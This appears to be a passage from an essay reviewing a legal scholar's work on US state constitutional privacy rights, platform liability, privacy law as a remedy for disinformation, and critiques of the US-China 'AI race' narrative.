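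State courts read their constitutions' privacy provisions very differently. California's voters added privacy to the state constitution's list of inalienable rights in 1972. Three years later the state's supreme court applied the right to Los Angeles police officers who had posed as students at UCLA to compile files on professors and students. In 1994, in a case about drug tests for college athletes, the court held that the right also binds private organisations. A claimant now has to show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion. The athletes lost, but the ruling lets Californians bring constitutional claims against companies, which is almost impossible under federal law. In 2020 a federal appeals court allowed such a claim by Facebook users who alleged that the company had tracked their browsing after they logged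 out to go ahead.

Even in California, the constitutional right to privacy has not fulfilled all its promise. Ozer (2024), who directs technology and civil liberties work at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, analyses both failures and successes in using it to defend digital rights.

Florida's 1980 provision protects people from "governmental intrusion", so it doesn't protect them from companies such as Facebook. It has sometimes given people more protection from the state than federal law does. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in records held by their bank. Florida's supreme court decided in 1985 that the state constitution gives them one, although it let the investigators in that case have the records. In 1989 the same court held that the provision protected abortion. It overruled that decision in 2024, reasoning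 that voters in 1980 would not have understood the words to cover abortion.

The text had not changed in those 35 years, which shows the main weakness of relying on state constitutions. An express right to privacy gives courts a legal basis for protecting it, but what the right covers depends heavily on who the judges are. In January 2023, South Carolina's supreme court struck down on privacy grounds a ban on abortion after about six weeks. That August, after one justice had retired, it upheld a very similar ban. Most Americans outside California and Florida also live in states whose constitutions have no express right to privacy.

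A state constitution also cannot restrain the federal government. In March 2025, Li wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle about access to government data by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump had set up that January. DOGE's staff had sought access to systems at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and other agencies. The main protection is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without consent. The act makes an exception for the agency's own employees who need the records for their work, so much of the litigation was about whether DOGE's staff qualified as such employees. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let them use Social Security data while the case continued.

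People can sue under the Act when an agency mishandles their records, but Allen and Muhawe cite a case that a court dismissed because the plaintiff could not show a specific injury from the loss of personal information. They also recall that when the government designed Social Security in the mid-1930s, Black leaders opposed recording applicants' race because they expected the state to use the information against them.

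## Platforms, propaganda and the idea of an AI race

Li worked on platforms before she wrote most of her privacy articles. At Yale she studied when the law should hold a platform responsible for what happens on it. By 2025 she was arguing that lawmakers should focus less on speech and more on data, at least when dealing with disinformation.

### What a platform answers for

Li's first Yale workshop, on 13 February 2018, brought together people from industry, civil society and universities for closed discussions about the rights and responsibilities of information platforms. *Beyond Intermediary Liability* (2019), her report on the event, discusses whether different kinds of intermediary need different rules. A social network can remove one post, for example, while a web host may have to take down a whole site. The report also covers the idea of a safe harbour for transparency. A safe harbour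 shields a company from liability as long as it meets certain conditions.

The second workshop, which Li's CV dates to January 2019, compared Europe with the United States. Li's report on it covers private speech regulation, meaning companies' own decisions about what users may say, and the effect of liability law on fundamental rights. The two are connected in a German law that, from 2018, allowed fines of up to €50 million for large social networks that systematically failed to remove illegal posts, and gave them 24 hours to deal with obvious cases. Networks risked a fine for keeping a doubtful post but not for deleting it, so they had a reason to delete lawful speech as well. Section 230 puts no such pressure on American platforms.

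In her introduction to the 2019 essay collection, Li lists contributors with different worries. Eric Goldman wanted to preserve Section 230 because it protects new companies entering the market, while Michael Karanicolas warned of censorship by platforms.

In her essay *Expand Intermediary Liability to Protect Reality Itself* (2019), Li describes how printers, then telecommunications companies, then websites became new kinds of intermediary, each with its own liability rules. The rules for websites are based on the idea that a platform connects people with information and is clearly separate from their offline lives. Li expects that separation to break down as virtual reality, augmented reality and "smart cities" full of sensors come to stand "between people and the world itself". She warns that whoever runs these technologies could control much of what their users experience as real. She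 adds that some harms already cross between online and offline life, including election manipulation, revenge porn and swatting (sending armed police to someone's home with a false emergency call).

Pokémon Go, a phone game that Li had written about in 2016, was an early example. Players caught imaginary creatures that the game placed at real locations, and homeowners sued its developer, Niantic, because strangers kept coming to their property to play. Niantic settled in 2019. The homeowners' complaint was about where the software sent people, unlike the disputes over defamatory forum posts usually associated with Section 230.

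The essay is less ambitious than its title suggests. Li wants the field to grow and the doctrine to change, but she proposes no new rule and does not call for the repeal of Section 230. She poses research questions, such as which company counts as the intermediary in a virtual world. American courts have since dealt with some of these harms through ordinary product liability. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car that had been travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. Section 230 did not block the claim because the parents objected to the product's design rather than to anyone's post. The same reasoning could apply to badly designed augmented reality glasses.

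Fake voices and faces also raise the question of which body of law should deal with them. In the summary of a paper she presented that year, "Not Another AI Copyright Paper", Li (2024) argues that scholars and policymakers rely too much on copyright. She thinks copyright helps the already powerful, from Hollywood to the technology companies, and neglects artists and people whose likenesses have been misused. She would focus on labour, consumer protection, and personality and privacy rights.

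The dispute between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI, on which CNN and Forbes quoted Li in May 2024, fits this argument. Johansson objected that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded much like hers. Copyright can protect a recording but not the sound of a voice, so her best claim would have come from personality rights. Similarly, a teenager whose classmates make a fake nude from a school photograph probably does not own its copyright. But copyright has also helped people outside Hollywood. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors paid about $3,000 a book, though many authors had to share that with a publisher.

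### Propaganda and personal data

In *Privacy and Disinformation* (2025), Li makes a parallel argument about propaganda, which she traces through successive eras of communication media. People have always lied, and mass distribution is at least as old as the printed poster, but Li argues that personalisation is new. Platforms collect data about each user, and algorithms use it to choose what that user sees.

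Russia's interference in the 2016 American election shows how this works. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, prepared different material for different audiences. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group, and some of the posts discouraged them from voting. Most Facebook users never saw what the agency was showing their neighbours, so they couldn't answer it as they could have if it had been broadcast on the radio.

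Paid advertising accounts for only part of this. Bassan's *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values* describes a twenty-year shift of public debate from traditional media to platforms that match content to each user. Facebook estimated that about 11 million people had seen the Russian agency's advertisements, while the agency's ordinary posts may have reached 126 million. A law on targeted political advertising would have missed most of that audience, but limits on how platforms use personal data could also affect the ordinary feed.

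Li thinks most proposed laws mistakenly regulate speech or the market. Laws regulating speech must satisfy the First Amendment, which has no general exception for lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Defamation and fraud laws survive largely because they protect particular victims from particular harms. A false story about vaccines may mislead millions of people without giving any of them a strong legal claim. *The Price of Disinformation* (Henricksen, 2025) examines why the law so often protects falsehoods aimed at the general public.

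Laws that force platforms to carry speech face a similar problem. Li wrote in a 2021 MSNBC column that Florida's social media law, which prohibited platforms from banning political candidates, was probably unconstitutional. In 2024 the Supreme Court returned a challenge to the law to the lower courts without a final ruling, but a majority indicated that a platform exercises its own free speech rights when it applies its content standards to a feed.

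Li objects that economic rules do not address the technical cause. If a court broke Facebook into three companies, each could still target its users.

She therefore turns to privacy and data protection law, which she argues deals with personalisation directly and is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. It should also be less controversial among Americans, who tend to fear censorship, and cause fewer trade disputes, because it need not single out foreign companies. The fate of the Disinformation Governance Board supports her point about censorship. The Department of Homeland Security announced the advisory board in April 2022, critics compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, and the department suspended it within a month. Li called the launch "botched" in her column.

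The TikTok case gives her constitutional argument some support. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had argued that China might manipulate what Americans saw and might collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. The Court relied on the concern about data collection, which did not depend on the content of anyone's speech. But the law named TikTok and its owner, so the privacy rationale did not prevent the harsh treatment of a foreign company that Li hopes to avoid. A general privacy statute that applied equally to TikTok and Instagram would be closer to what she proposes.

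Data rules can also violate the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescription records for use in drug marketing, partly because it let others use the same records. *Algorithms and Misinformation* (2022), a law review comment, applies similar reasoning to microtargeting, which means aiming messages at very small groups. It concludes that a ban would probably be unconstitutional, because the algorithms deliberately transmit substantive information, but that a content-neutral statute might work. A law against targeting voters with political messages would be vulnerable, but one against combining people's browsing, location and purchase records without consent, for any purpose, would have a better chance. Li claims only that privacy laws are "more likely" to survive, and that seems right if legislators write them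 broadly.

A general limit on data also affects harmless uses such as music recommendations, but a weak law would achieve little. If Congress stopped platforms from buying data about their users but let them use data on what people do inside the app, platforms could still tailor a video feed based on how long each person watched each clip. A chatbot could also still adapt its arguments to what someone had just typed.

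Some falsehoods, such as a politician's lie on live television, also need no targeting. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group that favours stronger privacy law, concedes in *The power to misinform begins with an invasion of privacy* (2022) that such law would weaken targeting without ending disinformation. Chapman University's *SCOTUS Preserves the Opportunity to Combat Disinformation* (2024) likewise treats user data as a powerful tool for those who spread falsehoods. Untargeted lies limit how much Li's remedy can achieve, but they do not refute her, because she promises only to curb the harm.

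According to *From Panic to Policy* (2024), foreign interference may sometimes have a measurable effect on elections, but its success seems to depend on conditions in the target country, such as existing distrust of institutions and leaders. The American military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed results. This evidence both weakens and supports Li's argument. It suggests that disinformation often does less than people fear, but if it works mainly on people who are already distrustful, then data that helps a propagandist find them is valuable.

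Between 2019 and 2025, Li changed the tool she recommends for one problem, election manipulation. In 2019 she asked for more intermediary liability, and in 2025 she advised lawmakers to move away from regulating speech. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because in 2019 she was already using "intermediary liability" broadly enough to include privacy, and her essay did not propose making platforms liable for more of their users' posts. In December 2019 she also discussed on a Lawfare podcast how prioritising privacy might help against disinformation, and where the two goals might conflict.

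Those goals can conflict. In 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on the site, citing its users' privacy. A privacy law meant to reduce disinformation would need an exception for people who investigate it.

### Competing over AI

In *Ending the AI Race* (2025), Li turns from domestic rules to how countries view one another. She argues against the belief that AI competition is zero-sum, with one country gaining only what another loses.

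In her 2023 summary of the project, Li distinguishes an AI Race, over who builds the leading technology, from an AI Ethics Race, over who leads in regulating it. She compares them with two older stories about consumer technology, the Big Tech Race and the Brussels Effect. The Brussels Effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way European rules spread abroad, often because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. Li argues that the stories of both AI races rest on outmoded ideas of competition and hierarchy, in which a few countries lead and the rest follow.

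She also distinguishes three ways for governments to make rules. Under regulatory competition, each government writes its own rules, hoping to attract companies or have other countries copy them. Under "co-opetition", governments cooperate on some matters and compete on others. They might agree on how to test a face recognition system while competing to host the companies that make it. Li proposes the third, regulatory collaboration, in which countries make policy together with companies, civil society and other groups with a stake in the result.

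Li argues that competition and co-opetition both discriminate against already marginalised people and reinforce inequality between countries. She may have in mind countries such as Kenya, where workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text to make ChatGPT safer. Kenya had no vote on the European Union's AI Act and has little influence over American policy. Rivalry can hurt people inside the competing countries too. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it had fostered suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent.

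Other writers have asked who benefits from the story of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology and defence companies invoked China to resist regulation and win military work. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *Techno-Federalism* (2025) describes the industry as a third regulatory force alongside central and local government, and rejects the view that the contest is simply between democracy and autocracy. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine comes close to Li's method by treating the choice of a narrative as a form of governance. Companies can profit from a real danger, so none of this work proves that the race is imaginary.

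The main argument for competing is security. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, calls AI leadership essential to American national security and quotes the White House's prediction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Export controls on advanced chips offer a practical way to slow a rival, which most policies do not, because developers need huge numbers of these chips to train the strongest models and very few companies can make them. A country with a lead can also use the time to test its models and repair its own software before an adversary has equally capable tools to attack it. Babic and Wong (2026), who consider "AI race" a misnomer, report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called chip export controls essential even though the company emphasises safety at home.

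A simple game shows where the disagreement lies. Two countries each choose to develop AI carefully or to rush. If both are careful, each gets 4 points, and if both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, the careful country gets nothing, and the result depends on what the rushing country gets. If it gets 3, each country does best by being careful as long as it trusts the other to be careful too, so dropping the talk of a race could help by building trust. If it gets 5, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so they need an enforceable agreement. Li is right that the contest is not zero-sum, because in both versions the two countries do worse when both rush than when both are careful, but the security argument still holds if the figure is 5.

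In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the idea that an AI race justifies deregulation, and his argument does not depend on trusting China. He accepts that AI poses national security challenges but argues that they call for stronger regulation. He calls the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safeguards "Regulation Sacrifice." His argument allows a government to restrict chip exports and still require safety tests at home, so even a strong case for export controls is not a case for deregulation.

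American AI policy in late 2026 mixes deregulation with control. President Trump rescinded Biden's safety reporting requirements and then published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). But according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, officials also use export controls to decide which AI models companies may release and to whom, partly because they fear Chinese users could use American models to attack critical infrastructure.

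China is moving towards similar restrictions because it has the same fear about the United States. That makes collaboration harder, but the two countries have agreed on some things. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points to a late 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, and to meetings between leading AI scientists from both countries.

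A larger agreement would require greater concessions. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the United States give China equal access to chips if China bans recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more capable successors. The institute accepts that Chinese systems could then quickly catch up or even take the lead, and thinks a deal would probably require parity.

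Such a bargain would slow the race, but it would not be the collaboration Li wants, because two powerful governments would still set the terms for everyone else. A broader process would also be difficult. *AI regulation* (2025) expects harmonisation efforts to form around clubs of countries with similar interests, and to struggle even then because the stakes are so high. Li's proposal includes more of the people AI affects, but the strongest states would have less reason to join.

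### Taking a rule apart

Li's next article, "How to Critique (Technology Law)", sets out the method behind this work and is due in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property in 2027. Li wants to bring back deconstruction, a way of reading associated with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida that American legal scholars used widely in the 1980s. A deconstructive reader looks for the oppositions a text relies on, such as public and private, and asks whether the favoured side is really separate from the other. Li combines deconstruction with ideas from sociology, media studies and other fields into a procedure for scholars and students, then applies it to federal administrative regulations on AI.

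Readers could apply the method to the Action Plan's call to remove barriers to innovation. The phrase implies that regulation impedes innovation, but the same administration supports American companies by restricting what their rivals can buy, so it already uses regulation to promote innovation. The useful question is then which regulations to have and whom they should serve.

Deconstruction is better for raising that question than for answering it. It can show that a safety test is not simply a "barrier", but deciding whether the test is worth the expense requires evidence about both risks and costs. Administrative rules on AI also change quickly, as the fate of Biden's reporting requirements shows, so a close reading of one may soon be out of date. A critic could also deconstruct Li's own preference for collaboration over competition, because if the United States and China did agree to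 slow down, each would probably do so partly out of fear of losing.
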